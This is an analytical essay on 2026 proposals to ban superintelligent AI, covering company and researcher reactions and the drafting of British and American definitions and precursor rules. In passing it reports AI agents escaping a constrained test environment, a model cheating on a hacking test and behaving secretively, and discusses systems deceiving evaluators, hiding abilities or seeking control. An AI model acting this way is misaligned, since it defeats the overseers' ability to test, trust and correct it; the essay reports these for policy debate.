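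Even a slowdown of a year or two may be too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

Anthropic's reason for not stopping alone is that doing so would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a company statement that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider deliberation that is missing. This is plausible for a company with close rivals, and it is also an argument for a law that binds all of them, whether a speed limit or a ban.

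### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the day Amodei's first essay came out. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He said OpenAI had been discussing the question for weeks and would also give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Gibson also reported that the company had delayed the launch of Astra to strengthen its safeguards. The delay came before Amodei's essay, so it was not a response to it, but the timing is unclear because Axios had dated the model's release to 3 September. A column in the Chinese outlet DoNews, *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, says Altman offered to postpone OpenAI's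 stock market listing if safety was not assured. That would be a much larger commitment, but an opinion column is weak evidence that he made it.

OpenAI was already asking for federal rules before the summer's incidents. On 2 June it published a blueprint for governing the most capable AI systems. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. Altman met congressional leaders the same week. His agreement with Amodei therefore fitted OpenAI's existing policy of seeking regulation and did not bring the company closer to accepting a ban.

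### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). There is no sign that Google changed its plans as a result.

Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most tasks, is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Anyone who believes that has good reason to want a ban, but Musk's warnings are a poor guide to what his company will do. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems and founded xAI the same year. He does not seem to have announced any slowdown at xAI this time either.

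Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed with Amodei. Parekh does not mention Meta among the companies that joined in, and Meta's positions on pacing and a ban are unknown. There is also no report that Meta changed its plans.

According to Barrett's headline of 23 September, "tech CEOs" urged the United Nations to act. The UN General Assembly was meeting in New York that month. It is unclear who the executives were or what action they wanted, so their appeal cannot be counted as support for a ban.

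### Nvidia, and Huang's attack on Hinton

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips power much of the industry, had opposed the calls for a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay. He then attacked Hinton in an interview on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, published on 23 September. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said. "Enough predictions."

In the same interview, Huang said that AI labs should not ship systems they do not control, Constantin reported. If companies applied that rule honestly, none could sell a superintelligence until it knew how to control it. The rule differs from a ban because it covers only release and Huang did not propose that anyone enforce it. Nvidia benefits when companies keep buying chips for training, and there is no report that it changed its own plans.

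In the quoted remarks, Huang does not specify which predictions he meant. Critics usually cite Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. A decade later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

Hinton's forecasting record matters because he admits that estimates of extinction risk rest on instinct. The radiology forecast suggests that he underestimates how long change takes and is too sure of his dates. That is a reason to be sceptical when he says that Congress has one year left to act, or that humanity has "a couple of years to adapt".

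Hinton's premature prediction about radiologists is much weaker evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because reading scans is only some of their work, and partly because hospitals and regulators adopt new tools slowly. Neither reason would help people correct a system more capable than they were. If Hinton is too early again, researchers will have more time to work out how to control a superintelligence, but the delay would not show that they had succeeded.

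In October Hinton answered with his comparison to a bus that might crash, arguing that a 10% risk isn't disproved just because nothing has gone wrong yet. He could also point to that summer's rogue agents. People had once dismissed the idea of such agents, but Hinton said "it's all happened."

Huang is right that nobody can check Hinton's figure, and legislators should not treat it as a measurement. But the case for waiting depends on scientists disagreeing about whether superintelligence can be controlled, and Huang offered no evidence that they agree.

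### The employees who backed a ban

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said that superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who works at Google DeepMind as a software engineer, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

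Scholz said that he was not speaking for his employer. The report includes no such disclaimer from Cerón Uribe, but nothing in it suggests that he was speaking for OpenAI. Scholz said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", while the bill would make it permanent.

Fear of the technology extends beyond the staff who want a ban. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said that the technology's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%, as Trent recounts. Hubinger gives an estimate close to Hinton's, but he works for a company that opposes even a pause.

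Far more employees have supported the ability to slow down. Earlier in the year, more than 1,100 AI workers signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the American government to support international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not say when anyone should use those tools.

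The difference in opinion is probably smaller than the difference in numbers. Employees risked little by signing a letter that their employer endorsed, but they risk more by publicly asking Congress to outlaw what their employer is trying to build.

### Do the companies want rules for their own advantage?

Critics quickly accused Amodei of seeking rules that would help Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals benefit the company. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It already ran the tests it wanted the government to require of everyone. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale.

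Others thought a slowdown would be good business. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allowed that the call might be sincere, but said the leading labs would benefit from time to deal with the overhangs created by their models' rapid improvement. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Investors do not seem to have minded Anthropic's delays. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced them, though one morning's trading shows little about their long-term cost.

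Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the proposed antitrust waiver a ruse. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can use the agreement to protect their profits, which is why the law restricts such deals.

Uncertainty about antitrust law does discourage labs from cooperating on safety, however, according to an article in Lawfare. The article quoted a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Companies cannot easily test that offer if their lawyers advise them not to discuss it. A government could avoid the problem by ordering a slowdown or passing a ban, since neither would require an agreement between competitors.

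Karpf's criticism of the embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because the state requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that legal pressure, he thinks the arrangement will resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to expose. He also noted that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fraction of that and sit beside the company's staff will be tempted to apply.

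Amodei has asked for legislation on embedded evaluators, which would address part of this. A legal requirement would stop a company from dismissing evaluators it disliked, but it would not determine who pays them or stop them from wanting to work for the company.

The best evidence against the charge of self-interest is that Amodei turned down protections for his own industry. A company using regulation to shield itself would want federal law to override stricter state laws, and would want compliance to protect it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei saying that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that most states can exceed, and that companies that follow them should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. His position on state laws was less favourable to the industry than Anthropic's had been in June, when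 the company was willing to let a federal law override the states on the specific safety matters it covered (Anthropic, *Policy on the AI Exponential*).

Government intervention has also hurt Anthropic. Parekh noted that in June, days after Amodei asked the government to block dangerous AI, the government forced Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks.

Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic's strategy makes matters worse, because its race to build superintelligence encourages others to race too. Amodei admits part of this, saying that Anthropic can raise safety standards more effectively when it is in the lead, but that its lead also speeds up the field. Even a well-designed slowdown would suit Anthropic, because slowing everyone equally would leave it in front. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to explain as a bid for advantage, because it would stop the leading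 companies from building what they are competing to build.

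## Do researchers and commentators think a ban is wise?

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether a ban on superintelligence would be wise, even if governments could enforce it. Few of the prominent critics want AI left unregulated, and they object to a ban for different reasons. Some think superintelligence is too distant to be worth banning, while others expect it within a couple of decades and fear that a ban would make it more dangerous.

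Most of the arguments from researchers and commentators predate Hinton's statement of 7 September 2026. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected in October 2025 to the statement Hinton had just signed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun attacked the idea of a ban in June 2026, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposed the American bill on 3 September. Hinton's support brought the proposal more attention, but he repeated a condition he had endorsed the year before, so the critics had no new argument to answer.

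### The argument for a ban

Andrea Miotti is the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, which drafted the British bill. On 23 September, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an essay for TIME, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He had given his reasons at length in June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), which the online magazine Persuasion published. Together with Hinton's test of scientific agreement, the reasons in the June essay make roughly this argument:

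1. Leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and could succeed before long.
2. Scientists do not agree that anyone could control it.
3. A superintelligence that nobody controlled could cause human extinction.
4. Companies and countries will not all hold back voluntarily.
5. The benefits people would lose by waiting matter less than the danger they would avoid.

*Conclusion:* governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it.

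Miotti's main evidence is about control. Engineers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of data rather than writing it line by line, and its internal workings are opaque even to them. He cites Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. That number is surely a figure of speech, but Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar point more carefully in its November letter to Burnham.

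He also argues that a technical breakthrough would not be enough. If one scientist learned how to control a superintelligence, another company or country could still rush to build one without using the method. This is the best reason for a law rather than more research funding.

The June essay is weaker on benefits, which it hardly discusses. It also names no condition for ending the prohibition, so the argument has to rely on Hinton's condition.

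Several well-known researchers and public figures had accepted some version of this argument before September. Yoshua Bengio signed the 2025 statement and said the public should have "a much stronger say" in such decisions, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, the former defence secretary Des Browne called preventing superintelligence outright the common-sense response to a risk of extinction.

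The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has worked out in the most detail what a ban would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conditional ban, like Hinton's, under which governments would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

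Miotti suggests that countries could deter a violator with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, is unusually frank in saying that if other methods failed, states could carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. An attack on another country's data centre could start a war. Anyone who thinks a ban would need that threat behind it has to weigh the risk of war against the ban's benefits, and the simple version of the argument omits that risk.

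### Ball: nobody can test what nobody may build

Ball objects to the 2025 statement's condition for lifting the ban. He doubts that scientists could ever agree from theory alone that superintelligence would be safe. He thinks researchers would have to build at least large parts of the system and study it in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do that work, and that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

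He thinks governments would be the worst possible owners of such a monopoly because they already have armies and police forces. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence" in an October 2025 post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*.

Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years was above 80%, and perhaps 90%. He also accepts that AI could pose a substantial danger to people, although he thinks this less likely than the campaigners do. But he rejects the assumption that a ban would make the world safer.

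Zvi Mowshowitz replied the same month, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, that Ball had offered only two choices: either companies build superintelligence almost as soon as it becomes possible, or a global organisation with unchecked power controls it. Mowshowitz did not believe these were the only options, and campaigners have since proposed others. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

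In a late 2025 debate with Ball on a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, Max Tegmark challenged the claim that safety testing has to come after building. In the transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he says that before a company can build a nuclear reactor, it must calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that it is below one in 10,000 years. He wanted AI companies to make a similar case to independent experts, who would weigh the benefits against the harms as they do for a new medicine.

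Ball answered that regulators rarely approve a machine as a whole. Aviation regulators, for example, check that the turbines in a jet engine meet particular chemical and technical standards. He did not see what the equivalent standards would be for an AI system that can do almost anything. He also expected established industries to use a powerful regulator to block competition, perhaps by insisting that no model cause job losses.

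Ball is right that engineers cannot yet predict what a superintelligent system would do. They can estimate the risk of a meltdown because they understand reactor physics, and they have no comparable theory of superintelligence. But under Tegmark's reactor rule, a company that could not calculate the risk would not get permission to build. The lack of a theory is therefore a reason to wait, and also a reason to doubt that the wait would end soon.

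The events of July 2026 also count against Ball's proposed method, which assumed that researchers could put a dangerous system in a constrained setting and find out whether it was safe. OpenAI's agents escaped from such a setting, though they were much less capable than a superintelligence. If a superintelligence could escape too, testing it would itself be dangerous. A government laboratory would run that risk, but so would several private companies competing to finish first, and one of them could end up with the same dangerous monopoly.

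His objection does show that the 2025 statement's condition needs more work. If "broad scientific consensus" means proof, it may never arrive. Mowshowitz did not think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe either, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with other technologies. Scientists might reach that level by studying weaker models, although Hinton's warning that the decisive experiment could be the last one applies to the final step to superintelligence. Supporters of a conditional ban have to specify which research could continue under it and how good the results would have to be to lift it.

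Tegmark's position in the debate was also milder than the word "prohibition" suggests. He said a law need not define superintelligence, only the harms that companies must show their systems will not cause. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system, and Tegmark agreed that he was copying the rules for other technologies. Ball also expects governments to adopt safety standards for AI eventually, but he wants them to develop from experience and lawsuits over demonstrated harm, whereas Tegmark wants the standards in place first.

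Tegmark replied that it was reasonable for societies to require seat belts after seeing people die in cars, but that nobody would regulate hydrogen bombs that way, because one mistake is too many. Ball conceded that ordinary liability works poorly for extreme risks, since the damage could exceed what the largest company could pay. But he disputed how likely extinction was and said he had seen no persuasive account of how it would happen.

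### LeCun: too early to ban

LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but disagrees with both about superintelligence. In June 2026 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama shared Miotti's call for a treaty, and LeCun replied by comparing a ban to banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so a legislator in 1920 could not have known what a jet engine would look like or which research to forbid, and might have held back aviation without making it safer.

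The comparison depends on LeCun's belief that superintelligence is far off. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, summarised LeCun's reasoning in the House of Lords in January, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). He said LeCun thinks language is a small part of intelligence and the real world is complex and messy, so nobody will build superintelligence out of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. In October 2025, while still Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun called those models overrated and a technological dead end, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

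His prediction looks weaker since November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two days after the proof was announced, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that the hardest part of building systems smarter than people was probably already done, and cited the proof as the clearest sign.

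The proof does not refute LeCun, because a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, and few tasks outside mathematics and programming give an AI system such reliable feedback. Wang also has reasons to say superintelligence is close, since he runs a laboratory with that word in its name. Still, a technological dead end should not have led to one of the most famous results in mathematics, and it would be rash to base policy on LeCun's timetable.

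A ban could still be a good idea even if LeCun is right about the timing. Mowshowitz noticed in 2025 that the loudest opponents of the statement tended to think superintelligence was many years away. If so, he argued, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime. It would work like insurance and matter only if LeCun turned out to be wrong. The situation also differs from 1920, when nobody was spending billions in a race to build the first jet engine.

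As a precaution, a ban would have only minor drawbacks if the law were narrow. The magazine Reason objected that the American bill would already cover AI in everyday use, and a ban that broad would have major drawbacks from its first day.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, made a broader version of the same case in July in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti published in Persuasion. The UK Parliament banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, when nobody had cloned a person, so the article's subtitle, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," is untrue as a general rule. Kaplan's more serious point is that AI systems have only the goals people give them, so he thinks a superintelligence would wait for instructions. He also expects self-improvement to level off, as he says nearly all real processes do.

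Kaplan argued that the attack on Hugging Face showed a machine following instructions, and that people were to blame for the outcome. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced exploitation, and after cheating on the test, the model "dutifully reported its results".

But Kaplan's description fits Hinton's theory of subgoals at least as well, since that theory does not require an AI to develop desires of its own. Kaplan was also writing the day after the story broke, before later accounts described secrecy that is hard to call dutiful. Blaming OpenAI's staff for how they set up the test is fair, but it gives little comfort if staff at some company will eventually make a similar mistake with a far more capable system.

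Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thinks superintelligence is a fantasy but still wants to restrain the companies pursuing it. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he calls OpenAI's experiments reckless and blames them on the company's desperation to pass a hacking test that it saw as a milestone toward superintelligence. His argument gives regulators a reason to act on the race to build superintelligence even if superintelligence isn't coming.

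### What people would give up

Kaplan argues that a ban could cause more deaths than it prevented. He says the AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, or even one vaccine against every such threat. He adds that people may need advanced AI to deal with climate change, an asteroid or the collapse of food supplies. More than a million people die on the roads each year, and he believes self-driving vehicles could reduce the human and economic toll by 80% to 90%.

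Campaigners reply that people can have these benefits without superintelligence. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* credits "specialised AIs" with advancing science and medicine. *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, from the Australian business school publication UNSW BusinessThink, says that none of AI's achievements in diagnosis, science or education required a system able to outthink humanity.

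Tegmark also used self-driving cars as an example, but in support of a ban. He listed them among the controllable tools that companies should keep building, along with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and helps researchers look for new drugs. His argument about cars is the stronger one. A self-driving car does not need to outthink people at law, persuasion or AI research, so a ban on superintelligence would not affect it. Kaplan's survey of his Stanford colleagues also supports the campaigners' case. They told him that AI was transforming their fields, from chemistry to history, and he attributed this to "merely the current early wave of AI systems".

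Some of AI's achievements in 2026 came from general-purpose models rather than specialised ones. Claude, which also writes software and answers everyday questions, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found more than 10,000 severe software flaws, although Kaplan suspects that many were the same flaw showing up in different ways. If governments had allowed only narrow systems like AlphaFold, they would have given up these achievements.

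Campaigners would do better to say that general AI can be enormously useful while still well short of superintelligence. The Riemann proof supports that claim, because people retained control of the system that produced it. But the proof also shows why useful general AI will be hard to separate from superintelligence, since a general system becomes more like what campaigners want to prohibit as it becomes more useful. Ball predicted in 2025 that by about 2030 an AI system would have largely solved mathematics, sped up many sciences and surpassed people at coding and legal reasoning, without threatening anyone. He feared that a ban would cover it. The same system would also be speeding up AI research, which the British draft would restrict as a precursor.

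Some benefits would probably remain out of reach under a ban, so the question is how long people should be willing to wait for them. About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population of just over 8 billion. On the very generous assumption that a superintelligence under human control would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it existed, a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

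Hinton's lower estimate of the risk is 10%. On these assumptions, it would be worth waiting up to about 13 years if the delay eliminated the whole risk. If superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten, the limit would be more than 130 years. The case for waiting is stronger still if we count the future generations that extinction would prevent. Tegmark similarly said that a safe superintelligence in 20 years would be much better than a rushed one in three.

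The calculation assumes that researchers use the delay to make superintelligence safer. If they learned nothing, a temporary ban would only postpone the same risk, and the people superintelligence might have saved in the meantime would have died for no reason. Ball's worry about research under a ban is therefore more important than his worry about monopoly, because a ban that also stopped people from studying how to control advanced AI would prevent the work that justifies the delay.

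### Marcus: a pause, but not for ever

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the American bill. He considers "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" too broad and sure to leave the United States behind. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, possibly for several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. His opposition is more damaging to the bill's sponsors than an objection from the industry, because he has criticised AI companies for years and told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency.

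He also thought the proposal neglected the harm AI already does and was naive about how hard it is to measure a system's abilities. Others on the American right also preferred regulation. A week later, Townhall's column *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) recommended that the government concentrate on regulation and security.

Marcus was responding to an announcement, before Sanders unveiled the bill on 23 September. Calling the ban "unilateral" is only partly fair, because Sanders's office had promised the same day to push for international agreements. But the domestic ban would bind American companies whether or not other countries agreed, and Marcus could reasonably expect China to carry on without a ban.

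Marcus's complaint about permanence is stronger. He suggested that Sanders and Casar borrow wording from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre would still allow narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. Developers could build more capable and autonomous systems once they had shown "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Marcus likes this because it sets a high standard and gives companies a reason to try to meet it. Tegmark made the same point about drug companies, which spend heavily on clinical trials because the first to pass them makes a great deal of money. Tegmark guessed that leading AI companies spend about 1% on safety.

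A permanent ban gives them no such reason, and it goes further than Miotti's argument or Hinton's statement can justify. Someone could defend it on other grounds, such as that people should not hand over their future even to a benevolent machine, but the sponsors would need to make that argument.

The best argument for a permanent ban is that companies with billions at stake would constantly press any authority that could lift it, and would look for scientists willing to declare the problem solved. Repeal by Congress would be harder and more public. Even Ball gives this position some support. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the 2025 statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", because the "until proven safe" condition worried him. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised, having assumed that the condition was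 there to win over people like Ball.

Sanders and Casar therefore cannot satisfy both critics by changing the length of the ban. If they add Aguirre's condition to satisfy Marcus, somebody must be allowed to do the research needed to meet it, and Ball will ask who that should be. They could instead keep the ban and require Congress to vote on it again every few years, after hearing from independent scientists. That would avoid giving one agency the power to lift the ban, but companies could time their lobbying to the votes.

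## Can superintelligence be defined well enough to ban?

Whether a ban is permanent or conditional, companies need to know which systems they may not build, and courts need a way to tell whether somebody has built one. This is hard for superintelligence because nobody has made one yet. Three definitions were in circulation by the autumn of 2026:

- The statement Hinton signed in October 2025 concerned AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", according to Hardin's press release.
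- Section 3 of ControlAI's draft bill for Britain covers an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, get round or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.
- The American bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan reported. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

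The 2025 definition compares an AI system with people. The British one is based on the harm a system could do, regardless of how clever it is. The American bill uses both kinds of test and bans any system that meets either.

A definition that compares AI with people is difficult to apply because there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks, so nobody can say when a system has passed the halfway mark that "most" implies. A model could score highly on a list of exam questions but fail at running a small office for a week. The campaign's press release also refers to "most" tasks, while the preamble to the statement refers to nearly all of them. Signatories could accept that difference, but a developer facing prison would need to know which threshold applied, because an AI system might be better than everyone at 60% of tasks years before it reached 95%.

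Whether a system counts as superintelligent also depends on which people it has to beat. Under the "all humans" standard, it must outdo the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation. The American phrase, "human cognitive performance", could refer to an average adult, a trained professional or the world's leading expert, and today's models would do very differently against each.

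The British definition avoids all of this, and it fits Sobel's argument that superintelligence threatens national security. Prosecutors would have to prove what a system could do to the British state, rather than anything about intelligence, but nobody can safely test what it could do.

### "Match" or "exceed"

The American definition seems to have changed during September. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Reports on the bill they unveiled on 23 September describe a higher threshold. *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds",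 and Stan's account of the bill text describes a system that outperforms people in most domains.

The sponsors therefore probably dropped "match" before they introduced the bill. This isn't certain, because people often paraphrase such clauses loosely. Two summaries of an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, differ on the same point. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the bill's standard as matching or exceeding human performance across most domains, while Congress Docket gives it as "superhuman" performance.

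The word "match" could determine whether the ban applies to a future technology or to a product already on sale. According to Axios, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI. If the definition had said "match or exceed", prosecutors could have used his remark as evidence that OpenAI was selling an illegal system. With "exceed" alone, OpenAI could answer that the ban doesn't cover human-level AI because it doesn't surpass people.

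With the higher threshold, however, a system would already exist, and might already be hard to control, by the time evaluators agreed that it exceeds people at most tasks. Banning systems once they match people would leave a margin for error, but it would also prohibit valuable systems that people can still switch off.

The September summary also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the threshold. None of the three news reports mentions this phrase. Without that phrase in the definition, a company could train a superintelligent model, add a filter that made it refuse half of its tasks, and argue that the finished product fell short of the definition.

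The 2025 Senate bill had a narrower definition. According to LegisLetter, a system would also have to be able to operate on its own for long periods in open-ended environments, and potentially to modify itself to get round human control. Those conditions exclude a model that only answers questions, however well, and are closer to what Hinton fears. But the bill used the definition to tell a government testing programme what to look for. Evaluators can work with "potentially", but a jury would struggle to decide whether a system met that condition.

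### The British answer: restrict what comes first

Testing whether a system could neutralise the intelligence services would require letting it try or trusting a simulation. A system that could deceive its evaluators might also hide its abilities. ControlAI's draft therefore supplements section 3 with sections 4 to 6, which cover "precursors". These are easier to observe and appear before a superintelligence does. The home secretary would have to list certain precursors in regulations and could add others later.

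The draft's compulsory list includes compute, measured as the capacity a person or company has in chips designed or set up mainly for AI. The draft does not cap that capacity, but large suppliers would have to record who uses it and for what purpose, so that officials would know where anyone could attempt a very large training run.

The draft also names four skills:

- breaking into computer systems without permission
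- manipulating people into actions that are likely to cause serious harm
- acquiring enough money, credit or income to pay for infrastructure, services or staff
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological or nuclear weapons

An AI system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently". People may still be involved, but without meaningful control, for example if their role is nominal or they carry out the system's directions. These skills are a sensible choice because an AI system would need them to pursue the subgoal of control that Hinton describes.

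Some of the definitions are much too wide, though. Investment firms already use adaptive programs that trade without a person choosing each trade, and these arguably control financial assets independently. The examples of dangerous technology include "vehicles" capable of causing physical harm, which would cover ordinary delivery vans. The home secretary could narrow the descriptions in the regulations, and would need to, because the draft treats a deliberate "material improvement" in a listed skill as helping to develop superintelligence.

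An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI, judging by the evidence available at the time, would see it as a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. Regulations could set test scores that count as evidence of a material improvement, but not conclusive evidence. A company could therefore have broken the law even if its system scored below the threshold, and could still argue that it had complied if the system scored above it.

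More seriously, the draft does not say what the improvement is measured against. If it is measured against the same system before training, almost any new general-purpose model would count, including one worse at hacking than models already on sale. If it is measured against the company's previous model, a firm far behind could not catch up, while the market leader could keep selling what it had. Ministers could instead choose a fixed level of skill, which would be easier to apply and would treat competitors equally.

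The regulations would also have to deal with unlisted abilities that tend to improve a listed one. For example, a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding flaws in programs, so rules about hacking could restrict ordinary progress in writing software.

### Automated research and "material autonomy"

The remaining compulsory precursor is automated AI research, which the draft calls an "accelerant". Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains the case for restricting it. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, companies could soon run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers. Software can improve without new chip factories, so progress could be too fast for society to prepare. Kaplan and others expect such gains to level off, but a legislator who waited to see who was right might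 have little time left to act.

The draft does not restrict every use of AI in research. It covers only systems that act with "material autonomy" and do a substantial part of the work. A system has material autonomy if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It determines or materially influences the research's objectives, agenda, designs or methods.
2. No person has specified or approved these before each material stage of the work.

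Suppose a researcher approves a plan for ten experiments, and an AI agent writes all the code and runs them. The agent may well have influenced the methods, but a person approved them first, so it lacks material autonomy. Overnight it studies the results, invents a different training method and, before anyone has approved that method, starts an eleventh experiment to try it. If inventing the method counts as a material stage, the same agent now has material autonomy. The draft does not define a stage, so a company could describe its work in very long ones.

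The approval requirement is also easy to satisfy on paper. Under the draft's section on skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count, but the section on research has no such rule. An engineer could seemingly meet the requirement by clicking "approve" on a plan he does not understand. ControlAI could fix this by applying the rule to both sections.

The restriction is also stricter than it looks, because the draft defines automated research as the *objective* of enabling AI systems to do such work with material autonomy. A laboratory whose researchers approve every experiment today could therefore break the law by trying to build a system that would not need their approval.

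The text still needs a parliamentary drafter to fix errors. For example, the definition of material autonomy refers to its own subsection when it evidently should refer to the previous one. A court could probably work out the intended meaning, but defence lawyers could dispute it.

### One model and one laboratory

To see more clearly how the definitions differ, we can apply them to Astra and to an imaginary laboratory that trains models of the same kind. In this laboratory, AI writes most of the code, while researchers choose the questions and approve each design in advance.

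| Test | Astra | The laboratory's work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement: outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Probably no | Unclear, as the statement does not say when development begins |
| British draft, section 3: could damage security by defeating the authorities | Probably no, but arguable | Unclear, for work on more capable models |
| British draft: precursor skills | Yes for hacking, though having the skill is not itself an offence | Yes, if it deliberately makes a model materially better at hacking |
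| British draft: automated research | Does not apply, as the test concerns research | No, unless it is trying to remove the need for approval |
| American summary: matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Arguably yes | Yes, if Astra qualifies |
| American bill, as reported: exceeds people in most domains | Probably no | Unclear |
| American bill: could destroy or disempower humanity | No, on present evidence | Unclear, for work on more capable models |
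| American bill: precursor traits | Yes | Yes |
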